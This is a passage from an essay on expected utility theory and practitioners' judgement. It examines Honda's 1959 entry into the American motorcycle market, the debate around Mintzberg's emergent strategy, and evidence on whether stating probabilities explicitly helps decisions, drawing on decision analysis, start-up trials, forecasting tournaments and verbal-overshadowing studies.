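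The second step relies on the experience curve, the idea that the cost of making something falls as the total number made so far increases. Suppose each doubling of that total cuts the cost of a motorcycle by 20 per cent. A firm that has made eight times as many as its rival then makes each one for about half as much (0.8³ = 0.51). A maximiser who knew this might sell at a loss for a while to build up volume, and the consultants thought Honda had done so in Britain. But they had no figures for Honda's costs, so they inferred the costs from its prices.

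### Three hundred motorcycles in Los Angeles

The management scholar Richard Pascale interviewed the Honda executives who had set up the American business, and published their story in 1984. Kihachiro Kawashima, who had led the venture, told him that they had "no strategy other than the idea of seeing if we could sell something". Before leaving Japan, Kawashima had suggested aiming for 10 per cent of American motorcycle imports over several years. His boss was Takeo Fujisawa, who managed the business while the founder, Soichiro Honda, designed the machines. Fujisawa authorised $1 million without questioning the target or asking when the venture would break even.

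Kawashima's team arrived in Los Angeles in June 1959 and started with 300 motorcycles, split equally among four models. The smallest was the 50cc Super Cub, already a great success in Japan. The executives expected the larger machines to sell best in America. Soichiro Honda was especially confident in them because he thought their handlebars looked like the eyebrows of Buddha.

By the spring of 1960, about 40 dealers were selling 100 motorcycles a month, mostly the larger ones. Then clutches began failing and engines began leaking oil, because Americans rode the machines harder than Honda's engineers had expected. Kawashima recalled the larger motorcycles, which left him with only the Super Cub, a model that motorcycle dealers didn't much want.

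Kawashima's staff had been riding Super Cubs around the city, and people had noticed. The team began offering them to sports, hardware and fishing-tackle shops and to lawnmower repairers. They left a few with each manager to try for some weeks before talking business. Sales rose quickly. Honda's slogan, "You meet the nicest people on a Honda", came only in 1963, when the Super Cub was already selling well. Kawashima at first preferred a different campaign, but his sales director changed his mind.

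### The entry as a decision problem

An analyst who wanted to describe Honda's entry into America as a choice that maximised expected utility would have to add to what the executives described. The table compares the executives' account with those additions.

| Part of the problem | What the executives described | What the analyst must add |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Which region to enter first, whether to use a trading company, which models to ship | Building the business on small motorcycles for people who had never ridden one |
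| States | Whether Americans would buy Honda's motorcycles | How well each model would sell to each kind of customer, and whether the engines would last |
| Credences | A rough target, and more confidence in the larger models | A probability for every state |
| Utilities | Success in a difficult market, independence from large distributors | A number for every outcome |
| Choice rule | Asking what Fujisawa would do | Multiplying utilities by credences and adding up |

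The executives did compare some options. Kawashima suggested starting in Southeast Asia, and Fujisawa overruled him. Japanese trading companies could have handled American sales, but Kawashima didn't want people selling Honda's motorcycles in their spare time. The first shipment included the Super Cub, but nobody in Pascale's account had seriously considered making it the main product, or selling it to people who had never wanted a motorcycle. Many Americans associated motorcycles with oil leaks and delinquents.

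The analyst can still put that option on the list and give it a low expected utility, but Honda would then seem to have considered and rejected the idea rather than never having thought of it. When the odds improve, a firm will reconsider an option it rejected because the odds were poor, but it can't act on one that nobody has noticed yet. People noticed Honda's option because the larger machines broke down and the staff needed something to ride to work. The expert entrepreneurs described in an earlier section worked in a similar way, starting from what they had.

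The list of states is also incomplete. Savage requires states to cover everything that affects the consequences, so they should include whether a clutch designed for Japanese roads would survive American ones. Honda learned that this mattered when the complaints came in. A maximising account takes the list of options and states as given, so it leaves out most of the team's work in its first year, which was finding out what belonged on that list.

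### Beliefs vaguer than a number

Fujisawa presumably thought the American venture had a reasonable chance of success, but we can infer very little from his decision about how large he thought that chance was. As with the skipper's barometer rule, many combinations of credences and utilities would fit his decision, and he may never have had an exact figure in mind.

Kawashima's 10 per cent was a target, not a probability, and he described it as a seat-of-the-pants figure. An analyst who turned it into a forecast with a mean and a spread would be attributing to him an opinion he never held. The invented numbers may be harmless if they are used only to summarise what Honda did, like other credences fitted afterwards. They are more misleading if a reader concludes that good firms have such forecasts before they start, or that Honda would have given up if its estimate had been slightly lower.

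### What Honda wanted

Expected utility theory allows beliefs to change with evidence, but it takes the agent's utilities as given. James March, who had worked with Cyert on the theory of the firm, argued in his 1971 essay *The Technology of Foolishness* that people often don't know what they want until they have acted. A child made to try something may come to value it for reasons that would have meant nothing to the child beforehand. March therefore recommended treating goals as hypotheses and sometimes acting before having a good reason.

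Honda's aims in America seem to have developed in this way. In 1959 the team wanted to see whether it could sell something. By 1963 it was paying for advertisements meant to change what Americans thought of motorcyclists. Nobody had set out to do that, and it made sense as a goal only after hardware shops had started selling motorcycles to ordinary families.

A defender of the maximising account could say that Honda wanted a large and profitable business all along, and changed its mind only about how to get one. This is hard to refute and probably good enough for many purposes. But a goal that broad fits almost anything Honda might have done. To predict that Honda would sell to families instead of racing enthusiasts, an analyst would need a narrower goal, which Honda didn't have yet.

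It is also unclear whose utilities the analyst should use. When Honda's advertising agency proposed sponsoring the Academy Awards at more than $300,000 a minute, Kawashima hesitated and then agreed. He later doubted that he would have done it with his own money.

Some of Honda's aims were also hard to value in money. In 1960 the department store Montgomery Ward offered to sell 650 Super Cubs a year, about half the number of motorcycles Honda sold in America that year. Kawashima admitted that the offer looked attractive, but he refused it without consulting Fujisawa. Takayuki Kobayashi, his head of sales, told Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron that Honda had wanted to stay close to its customers, and that large distributors wouldn't look after a manufacturer's needs.

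An analyst can infer that Kawashima valued independence more than the profit on 650 small motorcycles. The refusal doesn't show whether 6,500, or any number, would have changed his mind. Fujisawa sometimes gave way on a similar principle. He had made Japanese dealers pay in advance for several models, but after a new scooter failed, he didn't insist on this for the Super Cub. So he would trade some control of his dealers for sales, but not at a fixed rate. A utility function can allow for this, since a firm in trouble has good reason to value an extra dealer more highly. The analyst would need many more such decisions to estimate how the rate varied, and Honda made only a few.

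### Asking what Fujisawa would do

In a later interview for the company's history, Kawashima said that whenever he was about to do something, he first thought about what Fujisawa would do in his place. Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron think this explains why he refused Montgomery Ward and why he began demanding cash from American dealers before delivery, even though some threatened to drop Honda.

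Fujisawa had learned both habits in the chaotic Japanese market of around 1950, when Honda sold engines to a distributor that fitted them into frames from a rival, Kitagawa. Honda delivered 100 engines a month, but Kitagawa cut its deliveries to between 50 and 80 frames. The distributor paid Kitagawa without trouble but was slow to pay for all of Honda's engines. Fujisawa later dropped a large and profitable customer for Honda's engines because Honda had to change its production whenever the customer changed its plans. Kawashima, who had worked under Fujisawa since 1951, had often watched him put a half-formed plan to his staff, see how they reacted, and take it away to think again.

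Kawashima was therefore following a pattern of action, much as a skipper follows a barometer rule learned from an older captain. The pattern may have had a benefit he hadn't foreseen. Dealers who have paid for their stock don't order more than they expect to sell, so when demand fell in 1966, unsold motorcycles soon piled up in Honda's own warehouses. Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron suggest that this warned Honda of the fall earlier. Their guess is plausible, but they can't check it against what would have happened if Honda had sold through department stores.

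By then Kawashima had returned to Japan. Honda's American sales had averaged 20,000 a month in 1965, and the company now expected 8,000 in September and 2,000 in November. The managers in America planned steep discounts. Some people blamed the Vietnam War and a weak market for expensive goods, which would have been reasons to wait. Fujisawa cut short a holiday in Germany, flew to America, and concluded that sales were falling because Honda's models had become unattractive. He arranged more bank credit so that the managers could sell the stock slowly, reduced production, and pressed the engineers for new designs. Larger motorcycles soon became the fastest-growing part of the American market, and in 1969 Honda brought out a powerful 750cc machine.

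Once somebody suggests that tastes have changed, an analyst can assign that a probability and work out whether new models are worth the cost. It was harder to look at a warehouse full of motorcycles and suspect the design instead of the price, and the managers who dealt with American customers every day had not done so. A model that starts with the right list of explanations leaves out how Fujisawa knew that a successful pattern had stopped working.

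### Strategy as a pattern in what a firm does

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg, whose *The "Honda Effect" Revisited* (1996) collected writings from the dispute, used Pascale's story to support his definition of strategy as a pattern in a stream of actions. People usually think of a strategy as a plan made first and carried out later. To find a firm's strategy as Mintzberg defined it, an observer looks at what the firm did over several years, identifies what was consistent, and only then asks whether anybody intended it.

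Mintzberg called a strategy deliberate if the firm did what its managers intended, and emergent if a pattern formed without their intending it or in spite of what they intended. In Pascale's account, Honda intended to concentrate on larger motorcycles but failed, and selling small ones to new riders was an emergent strategy. An emergent pattern differs from a routine because the people producing it may not have practised it or even noticed it yet. Mintzberg thought a proper planning process would have eliminated the small motorcycle at the outset.

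Whether a strategy counts as emergent depends on whose intentions we consider. Selling through fishing-tackle shops may have surprised Fujisawa even though Kawashima chose it deliberately. Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron add that refusing Montgomery Ward's offer was neither clearly emergent nor clearly deliberate. Fujisawa didn't know about the offer, so he had no intention either way, but Kawashima did what he thought Fujisawa would have intended.

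Mintzberg's definition is good for describing what happened without inventing a plan. It is less good for prediction, a weakness it shares with a utility function fitted to past choices. In 1965 the pattern was to sell small, friendly motorcycles to people who weren't motorcyclists, but in 1969 Honda was selling the 750cc machine to enthusiasts. A reviewer in *Cycle World* joked that its owners could look down on all the new riders Honda had put on the road. The consultants' account, in which a firm builds up volume in one size and then moves to the next, fits this change much better.

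Mintzberg conceded that good strategy usually combines planning with learning. Puyt (2026), in *Perspectives in Strategy: Mintzberg on the Influence of Ansoff*, writes that researchers are still debating whether strategy is best designed at the top or developed from the ground up.

### A report for an industry in trouble

Michael Goold, one of the consultants who wrote the 1975 report, answered Pascale and Mintzberg in the 1990s. He admitted that the report hadn't examined how Honda arrived at its strategy. It was meant to help the British decide what to do next. He said that telling them to try out new models and learn from the results would have been useless, because they were nearly bankrupt and couldn't afford many mistakes.

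The government did use the report in this way. One strategy the report offered NVT, the British manufacturer, was to make only 15,000 to 20,000 motorcycles a year and charge 30 to 40 per cent more than the Japanese, according to Classic Bike Hub's *Boston Consulting Group's Report*. On 31 July 1975, the day after the report came out, ministers told Parliament that they had refused NVT's request for more money. One speaker in the Lords observed that much of their statement depended on the report (Hansard, 1975). The decision depended heavily on whether a British factory could match Japanese costs, and hardly at all on how Kawashima had discovered hardware shops.

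Mintzberg replied that a manager who read the report would learn to stay in the office and analyse competitors, and would never find a product the way Honda did. This is a fair criticism of using the report as a guide to starting something new, but Mair found only two short passages in it about Honda's start. Mair also points out that Pascale took much of the tidy story he was attacking from a Harvard teaching case, which had added a lot of detail and enthusiasm.

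Pascale's version also has problems. The executives were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier. Mair cites a history of the company by Tetsuo Sakiya, which reports that Fujisawa meant the Super Cub to be an important weapon in America from the beginning. In 1960 Honda opened a large factory to mass-produce it, which Fujisawa hoped would help make the company international. Honda had also bypassed motorcycle dealers before, selling an earlier small model through Japanese bicycle shops in 1952. Mair concludes that the team needed to learn less than Pascale suggests, because America turned out to be more like Japan than the team had expected.

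If Sakiya is right, the successful option was on Fujisawa's list but not on Kawashima's, and the analyst has to invent less. Even so, the people in Los Angeles acted on it only after a wave of broken clutches. Kay (2004), in *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success*, thinks that only the naive will believe either story, and that Pascale's interviewees must have laughed as he wrote down the part about the eyebrows of Buddha. He thinks nobody can now tell how much of the success was luck and how much was judgement.

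### Why a maximiser would have packed the Super Cub

Honda's willingness to experiment may itself have maximised expected utility. Suppose that in 1959 each of the three larger models had a 20 per cent chance of succeeding in America and the Super Cub only 5 per cent, that these chances were independent, and that at least one success would be worth $20 million. Taking only the larger models gives a 48.8 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8³). Adding the Super Cub raises this to 51.4 per cent. The increase is worth about $512,000, or more than $6,800 for each of the 75 Super Cubs in the first shipment, far more than they cost.

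A maximiser who thought the Super Cub would probably fail would therefore still have taken some along. Kawashima's equal division of the stock was a sensible way to test a market he didn't understand, though it sounds casual. The calculation also shows why the team's readiness to change course mattered, since a trial is worth nothing to a firm that will ignore the result.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Honda's success refutes expected utility theory, but it doesn't recover everything the maximising account left out. The sum includes only possibilities that somebody has already listed, and nobody had listed the sports shops or the families. A maximiser could assign some probability to "something we haven't thought of", perhaps based on how often earlier experiments had produced a surprise. That would justify keeping some money back and trying cheap things. It wouldn't help anyone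 decide which cheap things to try, or recognise that someone who stops to look at a parked motorcycle might be a customer.

### One success among many attempts

Pascale, Mintzberg and the consultants all studied Honda because it had succeeded, so its case can't show whether improvising gives a firm a better chance than planning. We also don't know what would have happened if the clutches on its larger motorcycles had held. Honda's recovery in the late 1960s came from larger motorcycles, so it may have been right at the start about what Americans would buy, but several years early.

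Other periods in Honda's history would support a different lesson. In the late 1960s Soichiro Honda banned work on water-cooled engines because he wanted to crown his career with an air-cooled one. Honda sold 115,000 of the resulting car before withdrawing it, whereas it had sold more than a million of its previous small car in four years. From the mid-1980s, Honda's American dealers repeatedly asked for minivans and sports-utility vehicles. Although Honda had once let fishing-tackle shops show it what to sell, it took about ten years to respond to the dealers.

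## What changes when practitioners make probabilities explicit

Even if expected utility theory describes skilled people poorly, it might be good advice for them, because they might do better if they stated their probabilities and values. For example, Honda's managers might have noticed sooner that they were wrong if they had written down how many minivans they expected Americans to buy.

### Separating beliefs from values

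In *Bayesian Mindset*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues for trying to make probabilities explicit. He thinks people often can't tell what they are disagreeing about, because they argue about what will happen and what matters at the same time. He suggests restating an opinion in three steps. Someone who supports a bill first says what they expect to observe if it passes, such as a fall in unemployment. They then say how likely that fall is, perhaps 50 per cent if the bill passes and 20 per cent if it doesn't. Finally, they say how much the fall would be worth.

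Suppose two owners of a charter boat disagree about sailing on a grey morning. Both value a calm trip at 10 and a storm at −30, but the first puts the chance of a storm at 0.3 and the second at 0.15, so sailing is worth −2 to the first and +4 to the second. They disagree only about the weather, and if they write down their forecasts, they can usually tell whose are closer after about 80 such mornings. If instead they both say 0.3 but one of them values a storm at −15, sailing is worth +2.5 to that owner, and weather records can't settle the argument. Without the numbers, the two disagreements might have sounded the same, with one owner calling the trip too risky and the other denying it.

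Numbers can also make unlike things comparable. During the pandemic, Karnofsky estimated that one visit to friends carried a 1 in 2,000 risk of catching COVID-19, and thought catching it would be about as bad as losing 80 days of life. The expected loss from a visit was therefore about an hour of life, and he only had to decide whether seeing his friends was worth that hour.

Another of his examples shows how a small change in the probabilities can change the decision. Someone considering a move to Portland sees a 50 per cent chance of liking it as much as home, a 40 per cent chance of liking it half as much and a 10 per cent chance of liking it five times as much. The average is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.2, so the person moves. But if the chance of liking it five times as much is only 5 per cent and the chance of liking it as much as home is 55 per cent, the average is exactly 1 and the case for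 moving disappears. Few people could tell which set of probabilities was right.

Karnofsky has his own reservations about the method. He warns about "modesty probabilities", where people give an unlikely event a 1 per cent chance only because a lower figure would sound overconfident. If the real chance of gaining $1 billion is 1 in 100,000, calling it 1 per cent raises the expected value from $10,000 to $10 million. He also thinks the method can lead people to neglect what they know but can't easily express, such as a feeling that an unusual management structure will go wrong somehow. He says some people act in patterns that tend to turn out well, and that we won't learn from them by asking which probabilities they had in mind. He recommends the method mainly for important decisions with a fairly clear goal where the usual rules of thumb don't help, and calls it a technology "with little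 evidence behind it and a thin track record".

### What a risky well is worth

Decision analysts do this kind of translation for firms. Suppose an oil company can drill a well that has an even chance of gaining $60 million or losing $30 million. The expected value is $15 million, but the company may accept much less for the well, because losing $30 million would hurt it more than gaining the same sum would help. Analysts often describe this attitude with an exponential utility function:

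u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/R)

Here x is the gain or loss and R is the company's risk tolerance, in the same units. The larger R is, the closer the company comes to caring only about the average. If R is $100 million, the analyst finds the certain sum that the company would value as much as the well like this:

1. Calculate e^(−x/R) for each outcome. This gives e^(−0.6) = 0.549 for the gain and e^(0.3) = 1.350 for the loss.
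2. Weight the results by their probabilities and add them up, which gives 0.949.
3. Take the natural logarithm and multiply by −R. The result is about $5.2 million.

Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who gave decision analysis its name, had a simple way to find R, a company's risk tolerance. The analyst asks executives to imagine an even chance of winning some sum or losing half of it, and raises the sum until they are indifferent between taking and refusing the gamble. That sum is approximately R. The oil well has the same form, so a company that is indifferent about drilling it has a risk tolerance of about $60 million by this method (the exact figure is $62 million). In 1988 Howard reported that three large companies had risk tolerances of about 6 per cent of their sales, or a little more than a year's profit. Other firms can use these ratios as a rough check on their answers.

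The calculation helps with decisions that an executive might find hard to judge by feel. With a risk tolerance of $100 million, a half share in the well is worth about $5.0 million, almost as much as the whole well. Half shares in two independent wells of this kind are worth $10 million and require no more money than one whole well. A rule against risking more than $20 million on any one well would also lead the company to look for partners, but the company couldn't use it to work out how much to charge them.

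Stating a company's risk tolerance can also reveal that its managers are applying different standards. Richard Thaler asked 23 executives from the same company whether they would accept, for their own division, an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million. Only three said they would. Their chief executive wanted all 23 to accept, because the investments would together gain $11.5 million on average and, if they were independent, the chance of an overall loss would be under 5 per cent. The executives who refused were behaving as if the company had a risk tolerance of no more than about $2 million. They may have been protecting their own jobs, in which case telling them the company's risk tolerance wouldn't change much unless their bosses also stopped blaming them for unlucky losses.

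There is little good evidence that decision analysis makes firms richer. The decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Kwit reviewed 178 projects at Eastman Kodak from the 1990s and estimated that decision analysis had added around a billion dollars. But such estimates depend heavily on the analysts' own forecasts of what each option would bring, and Kodak had no comparison group that went without the analysis. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012 after photography went digital. Its analyses may still have been good, because a firm can choose well among the projects it considers and still miss a bigger problem.

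### Training founders to doubt their ideas

Researchers have run randomised trials of a simpler practice, which is testing business ideas as hypotheses. In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), Arnaldo Camuffo and three colleagues randomly divided 116 Italian start-ups into two groups. Both groups attended ten training sessions on how to get feedback from the market and judge whether an idea was feasible. The trainers also taught one group to set out a theory of why their idea should work, derive hypotheses from it and test them rigorously. The other group followed their intuitions, which mostly led them to familiar methods such as trial and error.

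Over about a year, the founders who learned to test hypotheses earned more revenue and were more likely to switch to a different idea, but were no more likely to give up. The revenue result is somewhat uncertain, because many start-ups earn little or nothing in their first year and a few successful ones can raise a group's average considerably.

The trainers taught founders to take a promising idea, write down what would have to be true for it to work, and then try to prove themselves wrong. They didn't teach founders to calculate expected utilities. According to Innovation Growth Lab's *Confused or unimaginative*, the researchers think of the method as a "rational heuristic", meaning a set of behavioural routines. The trial is therefore good evidence that a better routine can improve on intuition, but only indirect evidence about the effect of stating probabilities and utilities.

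*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 759 firms in four trials. These appear to include the original trial, so the study isn't a completely independent check. This time the trained founders were more likely to abandon their ideas. They also tended to make a few major changes of direction, while other founders made none or kept changing. *The Science of Navigating Business Uncertainty*, a summary from SDA Bocconi, the business school where several of the researchers work, reports that the effects were similar across the trials and depended on how fully founders adopted the method. Founders who apply what they learn may be more diligent anyway, so the safest comparison is still between everyone offered the training and everyone not offered it.

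Several of the same researchers, with Ajay Agrawal and others, have since developed an approach they call Bayesian entrepreneurship. They model a founder as someone who starts with a credence that an idea is good, runs experiments and updates the credence on the results. Suppose that 20 out of 100 ideas are good, and that 60 per cent of the good ideas and 40 per cent of the bad ones pass an informal test. Founders then pursue 12 good ideas and 32 bad ones, so an idea that passes has a 12/44, or 27 per cent, chance of being good. If 80 per cent of the good ideas and 20 per cent of the bad ones pass a stricter test, founders pursue 16 of each, and the chance rises to 50 per cent.

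With the stricter test, founders abandon 12 more ideas but keep more of the good ones. If 80 of the 100 ideas had been good, the same test would have led them to abandon 12 fewer. So the effect of good training on abandonment depends on the ideas founders start with. This may be one reason the original trial and the larger study differed, and chance may be another. The model is an as-if description here, because founders could get these results by following the routine without ever saying that their idea had a 27 per cent chance.

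### How much accuracy vague words lose

Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess the plan. They privately put the chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro at about 30 per cent, but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this as encouragement. The general who drafted the report later said he had expected people to read the phrase as "not too good".

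*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) opens with this story and then measures how much vague language reduces accuracy. The data come from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In the sample, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 numerical forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers compared the forecasts' accuracy before and after rounding.

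They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 60 per cent chance scores 0.4² = 0.16 if it happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. To imitate vague language, the researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100 per cent into ranges and moved each forecast to the middle of its range. For example, a phrase like "we judge that" means only that something is more likely than not, so they treated it as 75 per cent. The table shows how much this increased the average error.

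| Forecasters | Seven official phrases, such as "very likely" | Three levels of confidence | Likely or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2 per cent of performers in a year of the tournament. Rounding increases their error by such large percentages partly because their errors were so small to begin with. If events that someone rates at 98 per cent happen 98 per cent of the time, the forecaster's average squared error is 0.0196. Rounding to 75 per cent adds 0.23² = 0.0529, which nearly quadruples the error. For events rated at 60 per cent, rounding to 75 per cent raises the error from 0.24 to 0.2625, an increase of 9 per cent. Averages also overstate the typical increase. On the median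 question, reducing the superforecasters' estimates to "likely" or "unlikely" increased their error by 142 per cent.

Most of the benefit comes from being moderately precise. Replacing ordinary forecasters' figures with the seven phrases that American intelligence agencies define as ranges of probability reduced their accuracy by less than 1 per cent. The forecasters seldom tried to be very exact, and about three quarters of their figures were multiples of five percentage points.

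But even a small loss of accuracy can matter when a decision depends on a threshold. The official term "unlikely" covers 20 to 45 per cent. A skipper who should sail whenever the chance of a storm is below 25 per cent hears "unlikely", assumes the middle of the range and stays in port. If the forecaster meant 22 per cent, sailing would have been worth +1.2.

The forum post *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* harshly criticises methods that rely on rounding, but a commenter replies that their value depends on how one scores the forecasts. A bigger limitation is that everyone in the tournament gave a number. Friedman and colleagues showed that those numbers contained information that vaguer language would have lost, but they didn't randomly assign some people to give numbers and others to use words, so the study can't show whether producing a number makes anyone think more carefully. The forecasts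 also covered only 76 days ahead on average, and Kennedy's advisers might have found it harder to put a useful figure on the effects of an invasion years later.

The tournament offers some evidence about practice with probabilities. The organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to an hour of online training on subjects such as base rates and common biases, and some to teams. Forecasters with both training and a team averaged an error score of 0.136, 28 per cent lower than the 0.189 for untrained people working alone. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of teamwork.

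Asking for numbers can also have drawbacks. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants given probabilities as numbers instead of words were less willing to support risky actions and keener to gather more information. But when participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves, stating them as numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the poorer forecasters. So the advice to use numbers probably works best for people who also check their estimates against outcomes and learn from the results.

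### Golfers who described their putting

Putting a skill into words can also interfere with it. In 2008 the psychologists Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson asked 80 golfers to putt from 183 cm until they holed three in a row. Half of them then spent five minutes describing what they remembered of their putting, while the others did an unrelated verbal task. Then they all had to hole three in a row again.

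Chauvel, Maquestiaux and colleagues (2012), in *Novice motor performance*, report that among the better golfers, those who had described their putting needed twice as many putts to hole three in a row as those who hadn't. Describing it made no clear difference to the weaker golfers. The effect on the better golfers is large, equivalent to a drop in success rate from 70 per cent, which takes about 6.4 attempts on average, to 52 per cent. But the number of attempts also varies a lot by chance, and the better golfers averaged about 42 strokes for nine holes, so they were decent amateurs, not experts.

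There seems to be no direct replication, but Chauvel and colleagues tried something similar with 80 people who had never played golf. Half learned to putt from long distances and missed often, and half learned from short distances and seldom missed. Describing the experience seemed to hold back only those who had missed often. In that group, the people who would later describe their putting holed 26.3 of their last 40 practice putts on average, and the others holed 24.8. Afterwards, in 40 putts from a new distance, those who had described their putting holed 28.8 and the others 30.5. Those who described their putting therefore improved less, but partly because they had started ahead, and a comparison that combined all 80 people fell just short of statistical significance.

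Thinking evidently doesn't always disrupt a skilled movement, and the kind of attention also matters. Toner and Moran, in *The effects of conscious processing on golf putting proficiency and kinematics*, studied expert golfers, some with a handicap of zero. They holed as many putts as usual when they deliberately corrected a flaw in their stroke, although the stroke became less consistent. They putted worse when they only paid attention to how they were making the stroke. In *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes*, golfers who said their thoughts aloud while putting did no worse than golfers who putted in silence. *Cognitive Mediation of Putting* reports that golfers at two levels of skill voiced more thoughts on harder putts, and concludes that skilled putting involves planning and analysis.

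Describing a memory can also do harm outside sport. In a well-known experiment, people watched a video of a bank robbery, and those who then described the robber's face were worse at picking him out of a set of photographs. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* notes that a meta-analysis and a large later study confirmed this effect. Experts may be less affected. Defrasne Ait-Said, Maquestiaux and Didierjean (2014), in *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise*, asked people to recognise fencing movements from videos. Describing the movements helped novices, seems to have harmed intermediate fencers and made no difference to experts. One explanation is that intermediate fencers see more than they can put into words, while experts have the vocabulary to describe what they see.

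The golf results need more replication than the results with faces. FORRT's *Enhanced expectancies facilitate golf putting* reports that other researchers repeated a different golf experiment in 2025 and failed to replicate its once promising finding that raising golfers' expectations improves their putting.

### Giving reasons for a preference

A decision analyst asks people what they value as well as what they expect, and asking may change what they say. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Before rating them, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while others wrote about an unrelated choice. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of students who analysed their reasons had a correlation of only 0.11 with experts' ratings of the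 same jams, compared with 0.55 for the other students.

In a second experiment, 243 students chose between university courses. Some gave reasons and others rated every feature of every course, which is closer to what a decision analyst would ask for. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither.

Under expected utility theory, students who prefer a jam that experts dislike aren't making a mistake, because their preferences may still be coherent. A later study by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used a better standard, the students' own satisfaction with what they chose. Students picked a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later. The researchers think that people often form satisfactory preferences when nobody asks them for reasons, and that asking draws their attention to whatever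 is easiest to say.

The MIT Press Reader raises doubts about the jam experiment. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions, so they may have forgotten some of the tastes. Five students who explained their reaction to each jam straight after tasting it agreed more closely with the experts, though that is too few students to prove anything.

Many researchers have also failed to replicate a bolder claim often linked to the jam study, that people choose better after a distraction because they keep working on the problem unconsciously. In an experiment with almost 400 people, about 60 per cent chose the best option whether or not they had time to think consciously about it. These failures don't refute Wilson and Schooler, who didn't make that claim, but they remove one reason to expect people to choose better if they stop thinking. The jam result still seems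 to lack a large direct replication.

### Which decisions suit numbers

The best evidence for stating probabilities comes from questions about events whose outcomes will be clear within a few months. Medicine provides some evidence too, from more than a hundred randomised trials of decision aids, which usually give patients the probability of each outcome and help them consider what matters to them. Patients who use these aids generally know more about their options and judge the risks more accurately. But most patients face a given choice only once, so the trials provide little evidence about people with years of practice.

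In the experiments that found harm, people described a practised movement, a remembered face or a preference, often just before using it. None of them had to state a probability. A golfer who works out on Monday how often she holes putts of various lengths needn't think about it during Saturday's round. Football coaches can likewise consult fourth-down calculations that analysts prepared before the game. Numbers may therefore be most useful to skilled people when they are choosing or revising what they do, and least useful while they are doing it.

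Hardly anyone has tested whether making probabilities explicit helps fire commanders, nurses or executives. Judging by Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, a fire commander probably has less to gain from it than a founder, but might still benefit when a new roofing material changes the odds.

A fairly simple trial with charter skippers could test whether stating probabilities and values is good advice for people who already have a working routine. Before the season, researchers would randomly choose half of the skippers and help them work out the storm probability above which they should stay in port. Each morning, those skippers would write down the probability of a storm and compare it with their limit, while the others would keep using their barometer rules. Halfway through the season, everyone would switch to a safer boat, and the first group would recalculate their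 limits. If the advice is good, the first group should do better mainly after the switch.
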